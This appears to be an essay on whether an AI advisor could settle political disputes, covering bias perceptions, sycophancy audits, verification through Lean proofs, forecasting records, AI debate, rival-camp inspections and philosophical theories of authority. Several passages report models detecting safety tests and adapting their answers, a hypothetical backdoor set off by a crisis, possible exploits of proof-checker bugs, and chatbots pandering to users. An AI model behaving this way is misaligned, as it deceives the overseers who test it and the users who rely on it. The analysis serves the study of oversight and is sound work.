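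Other surveys have asked whether people think AI is politically biased. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge the slant of answers from leading models. Both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, according to the opinion site Issues & Insights (2026). Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a *Washington Post* test that put political questions directly to the models. The results also suggest that the models are less neutral than they sound.

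Because Democrats and Republicans both perceive the slant, it is harder to dismiss as a Republican complaint. But the perception affects the parties differently, since a Democrat may see a left-leaning answer as simply correct. Perceived slant is also weak evidence about accuracy. An answer about tax policy can lean left by emphasising fairness over growth without stating anything false, and an accurate answer about a Republican politician's false claim may look left-leaning to both sides.

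AI companies have responded to concerns about political bias. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published studies within weeks of each other to show that their models were not ideologically biased, while Musk promised to make Grok politically neutral. Such studies may help, but they are unlikely to persuade people who already distrust the companies that published them.

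*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants, in which fact-checks were described as either written by humans or produced with help from AI. The fact-checks still made people better at telling true claims from false ones when they knew AI had been involved. An experiment with fictional social media posts, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to make Republicans engage less with misinformation. An AI label may put Republicans off less than the names of fact-checking organisations that many of them distrust.

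Experiments by He and colleagues provide better evidence of deference, because people also moved towards the chatbot's verdict when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people tend to think of machines as objective. Participants' choices also show that chatbot use is only loosely connected to political loyalty. Three quarters of moderates and more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, although all of them had seen a list of the news outlets it would search. They may have considered those outlets more reliable or recognised more of the names.

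The results suggest that people often use AI for fact-checking and often believe its answers, even though many think it is biased. This makes a shared advisor easier to introduce than surveys of perceived bias alone would imply. It also means that asking people whether they trust the advisor would be a poor way to measure how much harm its mistakes could do.

### Do chatbots bring their users closer together?

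Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the *Financial Times* is the best-known evidence that chatbots bring people's opinions closer together. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), it drew on tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users with real respondents' opinions and had these users discuss politics with the main chatbots.

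Burn-Murdoch found that Grok pushed users towards the centre-right on average, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. A conservative hardliner talking to Grok and a radical left-winger talking to ChatGPT would therefore both become more moderate. The result held after he accounted for supporters of different parties preferring different chatbots and for the chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

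The simulated users did not really change their minds. According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's original opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent). He justified the 20 percent by citing an experiment on AI persuasion, but UnHerd points out that the chatbots in that experiment, unlike ordinary chatbots, had been told to persuade people. UnHerd's objection about sycophancy is less convincing, because half the simulated users revealed their beliefs and Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still became more moderate.

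For any two users, the weighted average means that

*new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × gap between the chatbot's answers*

Suppose one user is at 10 on a 100-point scale and another is at 90, so the gap between them is 80 points.

| What the chatbot tells them | Gap between its answers | Users' new gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing (50 to both) | 0 | 64 |
| Slightly different things (40 and 60) | 20 | 68 |
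| Something nearer each user's view (30 and 70) | 40 | 72 |
| Exactly what each already thinks (10 and 90) | 80 | 80 |
| Something more extreme than either thinks (0 and 100) | 100 | 84 |

The second row also applies when each side uses a different chatbot with a mild slant. Flattery weakens convergence, but it drives users apart only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users already were. The choice of 20 percent affects how far people move, but not whether they move closer. The direction of Burn-Murdoch's result is therefore more reliable than its size, as long as both users give the chatbot the same weight. If one of them distrusts and ignores it, the gap can grow, as it did between Ann and Ben.

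*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), an audit by four researchers at Vanderbilt University, examined how much the chatbots' answers differ. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to play five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok. They never named their ideology, but they argued for their views and tried to persuade the chatbot. The researchers varied the characters' tone and repeated each combination 100 times.

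The chatbots came to agree with the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and sometimes encouraged users to act on their views. They also recommended different news sources and books to liberals and conservatives. For example, Grok recommended the left-wing economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive character. These recommendations could matter more than the conversation itself, because someone who follows them will keep reading one side's account of the world afterward.

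The answers differed less on questions of fact. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to the most conservative character in about 60 to 70 percent of cases, and to centrists and liberals in more than 85 percent. Its other answers to conservatives typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, regardless of the character, and Grok was nearly as consistent.

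Several features of the audit probably exaggerate the tailoring. Bisbee and colleagues say their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so the results are an upper limit on the tailoring ordinary users would experience. The characters themselves judged whether the chatbot had agreed with them. Many of the opposing views were also compatible, so a chatbot could honestly agree with both sides. For example, one conservative character believed vaccines can be beneficial but that nobody should mandate them without accountability, while the liberal one believed doctors and regulators should judge their safety.

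So the audit and Burn-Murdoch's analysis conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A chatbot can adjust its answers to each user and still give answers that are closer together than the users' own opinions. It would usually tell both a conservative and a liberal that there was no evidence for the claim about illegal votes, though in warmer or cooler language. But it would be much more likely to give them what suited their side when they asked for an opinion, a news source or encouragement.

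Neither study measured whether a real person's beliefs had changed. The Scientific American article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports research that did test people, but on personal quarrels rather than politics. Chatbots were 49 percent more likely than humans to affirm the user's point of view, and people who received flattering advice became more convinced that they were right. If political conversations work the same way, a chatbot could leave each user with more accurate facts and more contempt for anyone who disagrees, and measuring average movement towards the centre would not reveal that.

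The tailoring may also increase over time. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' language moved closer to the user's as conversations continued. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a similar effect in long conversations and when a chatbot stores details about its user. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to increase the tailoring further. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to keep users pleased.

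Developers could reduce the problem by personalising less. Fortune (2025) reports that an MIT audit of 16 million chatbot answers about an election found that models could be sensitive to steering. One of the researchers, Sarah Cen, suggested that a chatbot start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user's follow-up questions shape the rest. Two opponents would then at least begin with the same account.

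Even that would not help people whose governments control different chatbots. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) compared DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and found that their answers to sensitive questions differed. DeepSeek had nudged Burn-Murdoch's simulated Americans in much the same direction as ChatGPT, so agreement about American domestic politics does not reliably predict agreement on subjects that matter to Beijing. Those subjects are among the ones where the American and Chinese governments would most need a shared advisor.

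## How outsiders could check that the advisor is reliable

If a government cannot work out for itself whether an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe, it might ask an AI. But then it also cannot tell from the answer whether the AI is right. People most need an advisor on questions like this, yet they can use its answers to settle a dispute only if they can see that it is accurate.

Human experts pose the same problem. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists and journalists for most of what they know. The researchers argue that trust in AI should rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence and falsifiability, which means roughly that others can show when the AI is wrong. Outsiders can verify these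 properties more fully for some questions than for others.

### Answers that a program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works, no matter who suggested it. Mathematical proofs can have the same property if someone writes out every step in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have too many steps for people to check by hand, so software does it.

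On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to have read in full, and was written in Lean, the formal language most popular with mathematicians. The next day, Lean's users certified that the proof was correct.

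The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons to trust Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a public library. Dozens of people had run Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a slightly different one. Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, had accepted every step.

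Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that must approve every proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that people also run independent checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

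Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose AI had found the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest if everyone had to trust the tool's results, but Sutherland published a log of each check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and other people could repeat them. One of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour.

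Mathematicians who accept the result are therefore trusting a few small programs that anyone can inspect, not Claude. A rival who distrusts all of these programs can write another. The mathematicians don't need to believe the AI is honest, because a dishonest one would find it just as hard to get a false proof past the checkers. Most of the public still has to take the mathematicians' word for it, but many of those mathematicians worked separately and would have been glad to find a mistake.

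People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible Lean version that is false because it does not exclude zero (for example, 0³ + 0³ = 0³). Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

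Checking can also take more computing power than outsiders have. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a much larger one.

Very few policy questions have a checker of this kind. To prove that an intelligence explosion would probably end in catastrophe, someone would have to define "catastrophe" and state assumptions about future machines, companies and governments. A program could confirm that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but people disagree about the assumptions themselves. Software can still check parts of an argument, such as whether a quotation appears in the document cited or whether a published dataset gives the result claimed. These checks require the advisor to name its sources, which Grok usually fails to do.

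### Forecasting records

An advisor can also earn trust by predicting events that people can later observe. Its forecasts should be calibrated, so that things it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, but calibration alone is not enough. In a simple example, three forecasters predict rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. Each forecaster's Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better.

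| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50% every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| Informed | 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are wet | Yes | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 100% and 0% on those same days | No | 0.10 |

The uninformed forecaster is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The overconfident one can tell wet days from dry ones as well as the informed one can, but scores worse for overstating it. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q* and reports *p*, then

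*expected score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this proper, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. An AI rewarded this way gains nothing by exaggerating a risk, playing it down or telling users what they want to hear.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses its own scoring rule to compare professional forecasters with AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals since 2024. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

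| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

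The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so averaging the opinions of many AI systems is much less reliable than using only the ones with the best records. If a shared advisor consisted of several systems, someone would have to track each system's accuracy to decide which ones to include.

Another comparison found similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to relying on that estimate. It adds that the people in the 2024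 sample worked largely alone, although teams do better. These objections carry less weight against the Metaculus results, because there a team of professionals answered the same questions as the bots.

Good Judgment's other complaint, that AI forecasters may be copying market prices, is more troubling for a shared advisor. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, an AI system did about as well as the market, and it cited market data as a main source in its written explanations. An AI that copies the market can build up an excellent record without any judgement of its own, but it would have nothing to copy on a question that nobody is betting on. Testers could check whether an AI is copying by hiding the prices from it.

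### Does short-term skill carry over?

Competitions like these can only use questions whose answers will be known within months. One of Metaculus's spring questions, for example, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It is uncertain whether skill at such questions carries over to predicting the dangers of the coming decades, and the best evidence so far comes from human forecasters.

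In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, with questions running up to 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looks at the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Forecasters' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the long-term risks were, so their scores offered very little help in deciding whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists about AI.

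This was a weak test of skill, though. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. The scores may therefore have measured skill too poorly to correlate much with anything. A larger set of questions will have answers in 2030 and should give a better test.

The results also show that forecasters with a good general record can do badly on a fast-changing subject. Superforecasters, who had earned their reputation on other subjects, gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

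Discussion didn't settle the question either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in the same tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's views much. If each group had an AI advisor with an equally good short-term record, the two advisors might still disagree just as much.

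Researchers could score an AI's forecasts without waiting decades by using Forethought's method of training it only on old text and testing it on what happened later, provided that no later text got into its training data. But the test would cover a past in which no machine could design its own successor, so it would be weaker evidence of how well the AI can forecast an intelligence explosion than of how well it can forecast wars or elections.

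### Debate before a lay judge

Suppose an advisor supports its conclusion with 200 factual claims, and the one that matters most is false. A judge who has time to check 20 of them at random has a one in ten chance of finding it. If a second, equally capable AI argues for the opposite conclusion, it can point to the false claim, and the judge needs to check only that one. The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it, so that a layperson can judge a dispute between experts.

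In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debates between AI models help judges who know less than the debaters. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with a single political chatbot, by contrast, the methods that made a model more persuasive usually made it less truthful. The results may differ because each debater had an opponent who could answer back.

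However, the answers to these questions were in the text, and no judge had a political reason to prefer one of them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used harder material. Its human judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views, assessed disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges heard two AI advisors argue opposite sides, while others talked to a single AI advisor, an arrangement called consultancy.

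Judges were between 4 and 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single advisor (consultancy), depending on the subject, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. For COVID-19 claims, the improvement was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, who had more false beliefs to correct. Because debate helped the mainstream judges about three times as much, it may have left the two groups' beliefs further apart than consultancy would have.

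The judges also made many mistakes. Rahman and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.1 percent for human judges, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. AI judges given human-like personas with particular beliefs did better, at 78.5 percent. Using AI judges would save time, but outsiders would then have to find out whether they could trust those judges.

Debate probably works best when one side can point to something decisive, such as a misquoted study. In a debate about the chance of an intelligence explosion, each AI could make accurate points, and the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give them. The debaters should also be equally skilled, since otherwise the judge may reward the better speaker. Two governments could meet this condition only if each had access to an AI about as good as the other's.

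### Inspection by rival camps

Besides having each camp build its own AI, Shulman suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that a leader's political allies could audit one. He compares this to election supervision, where bodies such as the US Federal Election Commission include members of both main parties because neither would accept oversight by the other alone. For AI systems that might one day serve as police or soldiers, he wants the parties to examine together how different guiding principles would work in practice, and a large majority to approve the final choice.

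Forethought offers a useful target for such inspections, which is to maximise the number of people who trust at least one competent institution that has examined the AI. A conservative voter would not have to trust the developer, or an auditor that liberals favour, as long as an auditor that conservatives respected had reached the same conclusion. Finnveden also suggests several things for independent evaluators to measure, and most of them need no access to the inside of the model:

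- **Whether it protects its maker.** Testers could describe the same safety failure twice, once at the developer's own company and once at a competitor, and compare how serious the AI says it is.
- **Whether it contradicts itself.** They could ask the same factual question while posing as people from different political camps.
- **Whether it leaves people better informed.** They could have people discuss a subject with the AI and then answer questions about related topics. If those people did worse than others who had not used it, the AI would be misleading them somehow.

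The last test could catch an AI that misleads people with true claims, but it works only for topics where the testers already know the answers. An advisor could also pass all three tests and still be mistaken, because the tests are designed to detect bias and dishonesty more than errors of judgement.

### When the AI recognises the test

Shulman and Finnveden hope that an AI can be more transparent than a human advisor, whose motives nobody can inspect. One reason for optimism has been that many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An inspector could read it and notice, for example, that the AI had considered what its maker would like to hear.

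That source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and they often suspect they are being tested. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. According to the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected.

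AISI focused mainly on AI agents that carry out long tasks, but anyone inspecting an advisor would rely on the same kinds of evidence. OpenAI has found much the same in its own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of honesty if a slanted advisor can often recognise when it is being tested. Suppose Ben thinks an advisor is as likely to be slanted as honest, and he gives it a test that an honest advisor passes 98 percent of the time. If a slanted advisor would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.9 and raises Ben's confidence that the advisor is honest from 50 to 83 percent. But if a slanted advisor would recognise nine tests out of ten and answer those as an honest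 one would, it would pass about 90 percent of the time, and a pass would raise Ben's confidence only to 52 percent. Even ten straight passes would raise it only to about 70 percent, assuming that the advisor's chance of recognising each test was independent of the others.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently, but an inspector who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether the suspicion caused it. Inspectors can make their tests harder to recognise by removing the unrealistic details that often give them away. This should be easier with an advisor than with an agent that needs a simulated company to work in, because a test question sent from an ordinary account looks like any other question. Rival camps could send thousands of test questions through the public service unannounced.

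Inspectors could detect a general slant by questioning the advisor, but they would probably miss a backdoor meant for a single military crisis. To set it off, they would have to imitate that crisis closely enough without knowing what the trigger was. Their other options would be to find the backdoor inside the model or to compare the advisor's answer with that of an AI their own side had built.

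## Whether such an authority would be legitimate

Even if the inspections succeed and everyone can see that an AI advisor is right more often than any human expert, people might still have no duty to accept its verdicts. A doctor who knows which treatment a patient needs can recommend it, but can't impose it on a competent adult who refuses. Philosophers call the right to have one's verdicts accepted "legitimacy", and they disagree about whether accuracy can confer it.

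### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that subjecting one person's will to another's can often be justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that authorities exist to help people do what they already have good reason to do, a view he calls the service conception.

Raz's main condition for legitimate authority, the normal justification thesis, is that people will act on good reasons more reliably by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. A walker crossing a tidal bay in fog, for example, may do so by following a local guide. A further condition is that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. This holds for the route across the bay but not for the choice of whom to marry, even if a matchmaker would choose better.

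When a guide tells a walker to go left, the instruction replaces the walker's own hunches about the route. Raz calls this effect preemption. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's description of an authority's decision as "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". A walker who keeps weighing the guide's directions against their own sense of direction will sometimes overrule the guide, usually for the worse.

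On this account, someone can have authority over one person and not another. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may have no duty to follow the government's view of which drugs are safe. An AI advisor could have authority over most people on vaccines but not over a leading immunologist, at least until it outperformed the immunologist too. In a thesis on political authority, Coke (2018) warns that people may therefore be justified in obeying selectively. An AI advisor meant to settle disputes would face the same problem if everyone who felt well informed claimed the pharmacologist's exemption.

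### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. According to Baril's review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she thinks that when an authority believes something, that fact should replace a person's other reasons for believing or doubting it. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe that instead. She considers deference justified when people conscientiously judge that the resulting beliefs will stand up better to their own later reflection than beliefs they would form alone.

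Other philosophers think an authority's word is strong evidence, but people should weigh it with everything else they know. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this "total evidence" view to AI.

Suppose an advisor answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, Ann answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the advisor will be right on about 27 of those. If Ann always accepts the advisor's answer, she will be right about 90 times. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only about 80 times. People who weigh a better judge's view against their own often give their own too much weight, which is the main argument for replacing their judgment with the better judge's.

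But Ann loses information if she ignores her own view completely. When she and the advisor agree, they are right about 95 percent of the time, and when they disagree, the advisor is right only 79 percent of the time. If she weighed the two views correctly, she would usually still give the advisor's answer, but she would know when to doubt it. She would give a different answer only if her own evidence were unusually strong, with a likelihood ratio above the advisor's 9. For example, she might know that she had once reacted badly to an ingredient in a vaccine, and that nobody had told the advisor.

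Lange worries that people will assume an AI has already considered such things. An AI that is usually right can seem infallible, and it may show no uncertainty when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts its diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it relied on, and who stops reasoning about the case, ends up with a conclusion they don't understand. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) defends the opposite view, that laypeople should typically defer to experts without using their own reasons at all, because the ideal of thinking critically about everything helps conspiracy theories spread.

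In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Lange recommends deferring to a recognised AI authority unless the question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence the AI probably did not consider. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version of replacement that also lets people disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases.

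Lange's exceptions would rule out deference on many of the questions a shared advisor is meant to help with. Nobody has validated an AI's judgment on whether an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe, so governments should not simply defer to one on that question. On X, Grok and Perplexity give opposite verdicts on about one post in seven. A user who sees both verdicts on such a post should defer to neither if the two AIs are about equally reliable.

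### Whether a machine can fill the role

Zagzebski is willing to count thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, but most definitions require an authority to know or understand more than the people who rely on it. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has pointed out that this requirement creates a dilemma for AI. On the usual view, language models have no beliefs and so can't know anything, yet their users depend on them much as novices depend on experts.

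According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald considers denying that the models are authorities or granting that they have beliefs, but chooses to change the definition of authority instead. On Hauswald's account, people defer to an AI when they treat its outputs as strong enough evidence of the truth to settle what to believe, and this deference is warranted if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that a system's effects on people's knowledge matter more than whether it has justified beliefs of its own.

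Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition of authority is too broad. Under it, a tree's rings would be an authority because they reliably indicate the tree's age. Bell concludes that the definition reduces authority to reliability. He would rather keep the ordinary concepts and reason about an AI as if it were a human source, asking about its track record, its biases and whether other sources agree.

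Mizrahi denies that language models are authorities for two reasons. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", which produce plausible text without regard for truth. This objection has weakened as models have built up good forecasting records and written proofs that other programs can check. The second is that a model cannot take responsibility for its output. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly argues that a machine's assertions can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains why responsibility matters to scientists. Many philosophers hold that scientific collaboration depends on trust as well as reliance, and that people can trust only someone they can hold to account.

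Sparrow's condition seems too strong as a claim about evidence. If an AI has correctly predicted 900 of 1,000 outcomes, its next prediction is good evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. But responsibility matters when a wrong answer injures someone, and people can take the responsibility that an AI can't. A public health agency could publish an AI's finding as its own, explain how it checked the finding, and answer for any mistake.

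### Expertise and the right to rule

Excellent evidence and a responsible sponsor would give people good reason to believe an AI advisor, but not a duty to obey it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone never confers authority over others. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund argues against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He grants, for the sake of argument, that some people know more than others about what a government should do. But he holds that nobody may have coercive power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified view is, roughly, a reasonable one, so unreasonable people cannot veto a justification by rejecting it.

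He tests it on a proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Education might well improve people's political judgement, but educated people might also share some bias that does more harm than their education does good. A reasonable person could suspect this without being able to name the bias. The same suspicion would apply to an AI that learned largely from newspapers and academic journals, even if it had a good record on checkable questions.

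The weak point of this requirement is the word "qualified". If someone who rejects all medical evidence is qualified, no health policy can meet the requirement. If that person is not qualified, whoever decides who is qualified has already decided whose objections count. A defender of Raz could also reply that the walker in the fog should follow the guide even if some reasonable people would have chosen another. Yet *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate.

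Raz and Estlund disagree less about an advisor than about a ruler, because Estlund's requirement concerns coercion. An AI that publishes an estimate coerces nobody, but the requirement applies once a government turns the estimate into a rule.

### A safe vaccine and a mandate

Suppose an AI that all parties trust examines a new vaccine. It finds that a million doses will cause about 10 cases of heart inflammation and prevent about 400 hospital admissions, and concludes that the vaccine is safe. The government then considers making vaccination compulsory for nurses.

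| Question | What the evidence can answer | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What does the vaccine do? | How many cases of illness it causes and prevents | Which effects are worth measuring |
| Is it safe? | How its risks compare with those of the disease | How much risk is acceptable, and for whom |
| Should nurses have to take it? | How many patients a mandate would protect | Whether that benefit justifies overriding a refusal |
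| What should happen to a nurse who refuses? | How many nurses would resign under each penalty | Which penalty is fair |

The AI can contribute to every row, for example by forecasting a mandate's effects. But two people who accept all its figures could still disagree about the mandate, because one thinks nurses owe their patients this protection and the other thinks nobody should have to accept an injection to keep a job.

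Under Estlund's requirement, a government can't justify the vaccine mandate just by saying that the AI is usually right. It needs an argument for compulsion, with the AI's finding as one premise, and a fair procedure for deciding whether to accept that argument, though legislators' votes can't change how safe the vaccine is.

### Values inside the finding

The table also shows that "safe" is already more than a finding. Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the advisor uses the word. Let *q* be the probability that the vaccine has a serious hidden defect. A wrong "safe" does harm *U*, and a wrong "unsafe" does harm *D*, because people go without a good vaccine. Calling the vaccine safe has the lower expected harm when

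*q × U < (1 − q) × D, or q < D / (U + D)*

| How bad a wrong "safe" is, compared with a wrong "unsafe" | Call the vaccine safe if the chance of a defect is below |
|---|---|
| Nine times as bad | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| A quarter as bad | 80% |

If advisors agree that the chance of a defect is 20 percent, one that follows the top row will call the vaccine unsafe, while one that follows either of the other rows will call it safe. The higher thresholds would make sense only if the disease were very dangerous or the possible defect fairly mild, and deciding whether either is true requires comparing different people's suffering. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists therefore make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis.

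Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report the probability and leave the threshold to whoever makes the decision. This advice suits an AI well, since an AI could give everyone the same 20 percent probability and then work out what follows from each user's own threshold. A legislature could also set a public threshold for calling a vaccine "safe" before anyone knew which ones would pass.

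Even when an advisor reports probabilities, its choice of what to report depends on values. If a vaccine raises the risk of heart inflammation from 10 to 20 cases in a million, the advisor can truthfully say that it doubles the risk or that it adds one case in 100,000. It can give an average for all adults or a separate figure for young men. It can compare the vaccine with no vaccine, or with an older one that costs more. Each choice makes a vaccine mandate look better or worse.

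In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) argues that it is a mistake to judge advice on accuracy alone, because an advisor needs values to combine findings, prioritize them and present them to non-specialists. In an AI, many of those values come from its developers. Špecián gives the example of models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, which sometimes withhold information users ask for because their developers ranked harmlessness higher. If a legislature relied on such a model, the company that built it would have settled some of the legislature's value questions in advance.

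### What democracies stand to lose

The philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to rule by algorithm, or "algocracy," in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher holds that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can understand and take part in them. The more a government relies on algorithms too complex to follow, the less people can do either. Refusing to use the algorithms could lead to worse decisions, and having humans review each output helps little if the reviewers can't follow it. A more accurate advisor makes this problem harder to avoid, because ignoring its advice does more harm.

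Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list the benefits people expect from democracy. Some are valuable in themselves: citizens have equal standing, authorise those who hold power, and can hold them to account and take part in public life. Others are useful results, such as persuading losers to accept defeat, changing people's preferences through contact with opponents, and drawing on everyone's knowledge to make better decisions.

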